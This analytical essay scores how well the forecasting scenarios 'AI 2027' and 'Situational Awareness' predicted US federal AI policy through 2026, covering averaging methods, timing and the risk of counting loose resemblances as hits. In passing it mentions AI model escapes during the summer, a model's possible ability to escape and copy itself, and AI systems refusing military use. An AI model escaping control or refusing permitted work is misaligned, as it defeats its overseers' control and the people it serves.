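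The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as forecast. Suppose those seven all scored 100% and the other eight, spread over three other categories, all scored 50%. The average of the 15 predictions would be 73%, but the average of the four categories would be 62.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged categories, because they think computing power is a weaker sign of progress than what models can do, and got 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction equally would have given them a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so they don't seem to have chosen their method to flatter themselves.

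At 65% of the scenario's pace, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking up 2027. Allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate of the pace of progress relative to the scenario to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may be because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but the best model reached 74.5%. Some measures had also caught up with the forecast. A member of the team wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that company valuations, which had been moving at 44% of the forecast pace at the first grading, were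 now about on trend.

The team's least accurate forecast in August was of public attention to AI, as measured by a particular survey. The survey showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to the three forecasters than it had a year earlier, and they wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. They may have, since candidates of both parties were soon campaigning on AI, although forecasters are more likely to question a measure when it contradicts their forecast.

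Neither grading covers the US government in any detail. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo quoted the passage in which OpenBrain reassures officials about Agent-1, but commented only on how well real models could hack or help with biological weapons. The clearest verdict on a government concerns China. In the scenario's entry for mid-2026, Beijing consolidates the country's AI projects and puts heavy emphasis on acquiring computing power, which Lifland and colleagues judged had not happened.

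*AI 2027* overstated the leading AI company's advantage over its rivals, an error that also matters for federal policy. In the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the real gap between the top American companies is zero to two months.

The August update also changed the team's forecasts to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The three forecasters acknowledged that their earlier documents had implied an adjustment for such slowdowns, which they had not thought much about. The change makes the forecasts clearer, but anyone who wants to know when a milestone will arrive now also needs an estimate of what governments will do.

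### FutureSearch and the fight over Fable

FutureSearch had been more cautious about timelines than the main *AI 2027* team, partly because it expected government intervention to slow AI progress. Its April 2026 check carries some weight because it had a reason to find the scenario wrong. FutureSearch found an "unnerving number of parallels", but conceded that it had no way to measure how many details were right or how close they were.

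FutureSearch placed the passage on Pentagon contracts in the scenario's early 2026 section, but it appears in the late 2026 section. This error affects the score because the Pentagon signed its direct agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, about half a year ahead of an early 2026 forecast but well over a year ahead of a late 2026 one. FutureSearch also quoted the scenario's later wording instead of the original.

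Despite the parallels, FutureSearch moved its forecast for superhuman coding by only one year, from 2032 to 2031. It also said that several of the scenario's predictions now looked more likely, including that companies would increasingly hold back their best models and that the public would learn of dangerous abilities through leaks. Events over the next few months counted against both predictions. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, and the developers themselves disclosed most of what outsiders learned about the summer's escapes.

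Scott Alexander made a bolder claim on Astral Codex Ten in July, writing that *AI 2027* had predicted "something like the fight over Fable". The evidence he cites in a footnote comes from his own April 2025 essay, not the scenario, so any credit is his, not the team's.

He was right that hacking would cause the first alarm. He also expected AI companies to be treated like uranium miners, which is not far from putting a model under export controls. But he expected the pressure to fall on open-source models, and the June directive applied to a closed one.

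### Aschenbrenner after two years

Harris (2026) evaluated *Situational Awareness* in March 2026, mostly using AI models. Harris supplied the prompts and the framing, Anthropic's Claude checked the main claims against evidence from web searches, and Google's Gemini criticized the result in two rounds. This method covers a 165-page text with little human effort, but the grades depend on what evidence a model finds and how it weighs that evidence. Harris's readers soon disputed some of the grades.

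Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, according to the evaluation, was revenue. He had forecast annualized revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the highest figure Claude found was $60 billion. A reader replied that an error of less than a factor of two, with three months left, was not that bad, and Harris softened the wording. Another reader objected that the evaluation had neglected the US-China arms race, which much of the argument for the Project depends on, and Harris added a section on it.

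The readers also disagreed about the race between the US and China. One saw no sign of a race, because Chinese laboratories mostly distilled American models and had no competitive chip. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024 but saw little evidence of a large state push. This reader also noted that Beijing was holding up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips.

One commenter on Harris's post kept a running scorecard, which at the two-year mark listed three predictions as on track (the growth of AI's abilities, the pace of scaling and capital spending), one as wrong (that open-source models would fade) and two as open. The commenter also put the best Chinese models only three to six months behind the frontier. If that is right, guarding an American company's model weights would protect a lead of a few months, which weakens Aschenbrenner's security argument for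 a government project.

The Project is one of the two predictions still open, along with AGI by 2027. The forecast runs to 2028, so calling it open is fair, but some evidence already counts against it. Aschenbrenner thought the Project could be under way by late 2026, and it is not. He also expected a frightening demonstration to help bring it about. Mythos Preview was arguably such a demonstration, but the administration responded with voluntary testing.

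### The nine assumptions, point by point

The table applies the five points of comparison to the nine assumptions from *AI 2027* (1 to 8) and *Situational Awareness* (9). "Open" means the forecast date has not passed and nothing has clearly shown whether the assumption was right.

| Assumption | Direction | Timing | Trigger | Tool | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading company | Right | More than a year early | Right: no single alarm | Right: a contract | Right department, but four companies |
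| 2. A few dozen officials know the best unreleased model | Right, as far as anyone can tell | Open | Right so far: companies choose what to show | Different: testing agreements and a framework | Partly right: the NSA and CISA, but also the Treasury |
| 3. Hacking makes AI a top priority | Right, though its exact rank is unknown | About ten months early | Right | Different: voluntary testing instead of contract terms | Right: the White House |
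| 4. The president rejects nationalization | Right so far | A few months early | Wrong: an interviewer's question | None in either case | Right: the president |
| 5. Federal security staff and clearances at the company | No sign yet | Open | No publicly confirmed theft | None yet | None yet |
| 6. Trailing companies ask for binding rules and the White House does not impose them | Right so far | About ten months early | Wrong: a close race and fear of automated research | Different: a voluntary accord | Wrong: the leaders asked |
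| 7. Tighter chip controls, and a plan to concentrate computing power under the DPA | Mixed: H200 sales allowed, rentals restricted | Open | Different: a corporate scandal and a contract dispute | Right tools, but the DPA threat had another purpose | Partly right: the Pentagon made the DPA threat |
| 8. The government helps manage the company; Congress issues subpoenas but passes no law | Partly right: subpoenas and no law, but no shared management | Open | Loosely similar: a press report of dismissed warnings | Different: consumer protection law | Wrong so far: the FTC |
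| 9. A joint AGI project with trillions from Congress | No sign yet | Open until the end of 2028 | A frightening demonstration came without the project | Different: a science program | Different: the Energy Department |

The scenarios were most accurate about the direction of federal AI policy and least accurate about the tools and actors involved. These errors arose largely because a White House dealing with several similar companies has different options from one dealing with a single leader like OpenBrain.

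Every event with a timing verdict came early, but this is partly because the comparison was made in December 2026. A step forecast for 2027 may have come early or not have happened yet, but it cannot be late. Only the first assumption has reached its date. If 2027 passes without security clearances or a government share in management, the table will give much less of an impression that the government acted earlier than the scenarios assumed.

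The last part of assumption 8 could also soon prove wrong. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people following the issue thought only one AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were still preparing it.

Predictions about Congress are also harder to score than the table suggests. In *AI 2027*, Congress is too poorly informed to matter until the leak. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable on April 16, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One member after another voiced alarm about fake pornographic images, federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and AI systems refusing to let the military use lethal force. This counts against the scenario if the test is only whether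 Congress was anxious about AI, but it might not if the test is whether Congress was anxious about the dangers the scenario describes.

### One briefing on three clocks

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, places the briefing on Agent-2 in February 2027. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so by the calendar, Washington's alarm over a model that could hack came ten months earlier than in the scenario. Whether that counts as an early reaction depends on the starting point used for the comparison.

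The authors' grading supplies another clock. If AI moves at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events of its first 22 months should take

22 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 34 months,

which puts the briefing in about February 2028. The real alarm came 22 months before that. With the August estimates of 70% to 90%, the briefing would fall somewhere between spring and late 2027, which is still well after April 2026.

At 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the twelve months to April 2026 cover about eight months of the scenario, which takes it to December 2025. At that point, OpenBrain has only Agent-1 and is assuring officials that the model will refuse malicious requests. At this slower pace, AI 2027 would have the administration still hearing those reassurances in April 2026, when it was actually starting work on a framework for testing models.

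The federal government was roughly on time by a third measure, which counts from the event that triggered its response. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027 and briefs officials in February. According to Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026. It announced the model six weeks later. The Commerce Department announced its new testing agreements four weeks after that, and Trump signed his order another four weeks later.

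The third clock also helps explain the other two. The 65% is an average over many measures, and hacking seems to have run far ahead of it. Real officials may have responded early because they met the same problem sooner, so their response is only weak evidence that they are more alert than the fictional ones. The match with Agent-2 is incomplete, though. FutureSearch judged in April that Mythos Preview had not reached Agent-2's possible ability to escape, survive and copy itself.

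### When a resemblance counts as a hit

The most common mistake in scoring a scenario is to treat a resemblance as a correct prediction. FutureSearch matched Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview with a line about OpenBrain keeping its model internal and confining knowledge of it to an "elite silo". Anthropic, however, had announced its model publicly and given about 40 organizations access to it. Both companies withheld a model from the public, but Anthropic's release lacked the secrecy that drives the rest of the story.

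The Defense Production Act is a similar case. Hegseth's threat and the fictional plan both involved the statute but had little else in common, although FutureSearch wrote that the Pentagon had threatened "exactly that".

Other events also resemble the scenario, but only loosely. On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Trump and six executives signed a safety accord the same day, and subpoenas followed in October. In the scenario, a leak to the same newspaper leads to subpoenas and an Oversight Committee in October of the following year. But the actual accord puts its committees within the companies' own boards, the FTC issued the subpoenas, and the accord was almost certainly ready before the newspaper report, since it was signed the same day.

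Part of the problem is that judges choose the matches after the events. A long scenario contains hundreds of statements, and a year of AI news contains thousands of events. If each of 200 statements had a 5% chance of resembling something in the news by luck, a diligent reader would find about ten matches in a scenario with no foresight. The nine assumptions in the table are less exposed to this problem because they include steps that have not happened, but anyone choosing them in late 2026 already knows which ones look accurate.

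Forecasters usually avoid these problems by attaching probabilities to well-defined events. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. *AI 2027* includes numerical forecasts of technology but gives no probability that the president will reject nationalization or that the Pentagon will require clearances, so nobody can compute a score for those steps.

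### No rival forecast

A prediction also deserves more credit if a simpler one would have failed. A one-sentence forecast in April 2025 that federal policy toward AI developers would stay voluntary through 2026 would have been right about the testing agreements, the June order, the August framework, the September accord and the lack of a federal law. It would have been seriously wrong about the supply-chain designation and the directive on Fable 5, but it would still have matched most of what the administration did.

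The rival forecast, "policy stays voluntary", would also have matched several of the scenario's successes. In assumptions 4 and 6, and in the part of assumption 8 about Congress passing no law, the government declines to act, which most people would expect in most years. The scenario deserves more credit for assumption 3, because the rival forecast didn't include hacking as the reason the administration would change its mind.

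In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says AI 2027 drew more attention than he expected, but he was disappointed by how little good work built on it. Some people submitted alternative scenarios, which he found less exciting than he had hoped. Even an unexciting alternative would be useful for scoring, because a dramatic forecast has to be more accurate than one that predicts more of the same.

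### Officials who read the forecast

Vice President JD Vance's reading of *AI 2027* came up in his 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, and Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) also reports it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The White House in the scenario reasons in much the same way, though Vance could have reached that view without reading it.

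A member of the AI Futures Project wrote in a reply to readers on its blog that the team talks with people in government. The member ranked reaching powerful groups "maybe third" among the team's priorities, after getting the ideas right and explaining them clearly. In August 2026, the project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation.

On September 30, the day after the companies signed the accord, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He asked for much more transparency and for the government to intervene. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to about 10%.

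In *AI 2027*, Congress passes no law to regulate developers. The scenario's lead author is also an advocate, and if his testimony helps persuade senators to pass such a law, the forecast will be wrong partly because of him. A warning can also come true because officials adopt ideas from it, for example if someone in the White House reads the scenario and decides to support security clearances for AI researchers.

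So far, the similarities between the scenario and federal policy can mostly be explained without assuming that the scenario influenced officials. Anthropic announced a model with alarming abilities, and the administration responded within weeks, which it might have done even if nobody there had heard of the scenario. Influence would be a better explanation if the match were oddly specific, for example if the government created an Oversight Committee by amending a defense contract.

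### Tariffs, scandals and phone calls

Some critics think scenarios make politics too orderly. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed to tariffs, incoherent export controls and decisions that seemed to follow "ego or whim" rather than national interest. The reader thought a televised insult from Xi Jinping could change American AI policy without changing either country's incentives.

Events in 2025 and 2026 support this complaint. Examples include the signing that Trump called off in May, the tariff on China-bound chips, and the rental rule that followed the Megaspeed scandal. *AI 2027* would not have led a reader to expect such erratic policy, though no one could have predicted the details.

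The team member who replied argued that if a plan works only when a major power acts against its own interests, that counts against the plan, unless there is a good argument that the power will do so. They did not claim that governments always follow their incentives. Checking incentives in this way is reasonable for a recommendation such as Plan A, but less helpful for a forecast, which has to account for whatever the president actually does.

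Lifland defends *AI 2027* by arguing that a scenario follows one path among many. Detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on five independent steps, each 60% likely, the chance that all five happen is about 8%. The team wrote two endings partly so that readers would not think it was confident in a single outcome.

Lifland partly agrees with the critics. If a wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include it. But the chance that it happens at least once in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%, so a scenario that leaves it out is probably wrong. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more such events, though critics would then have criticized whichever ones it chose.

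His defense applies better to the scenario's details than to its main assumptions about government. He told AXRP that on the most important points, including government involvement, the team tried to write what it thought most likely. It is therefore fair to judge *AI 2027* on its picture of a White House that manages AI through one favored company. Nobody in April 2025 could have foreseen a scandal over Megaspeed, but the November 2026 midterms were already scheduled and several American companies were competing at the frontier.

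If a scenario's wrong details are excused because it described only one possible path, its correct details shouldn't count for much either. Excusing the missing tariffs for this reason means also giving little credit for the fight over Fable.
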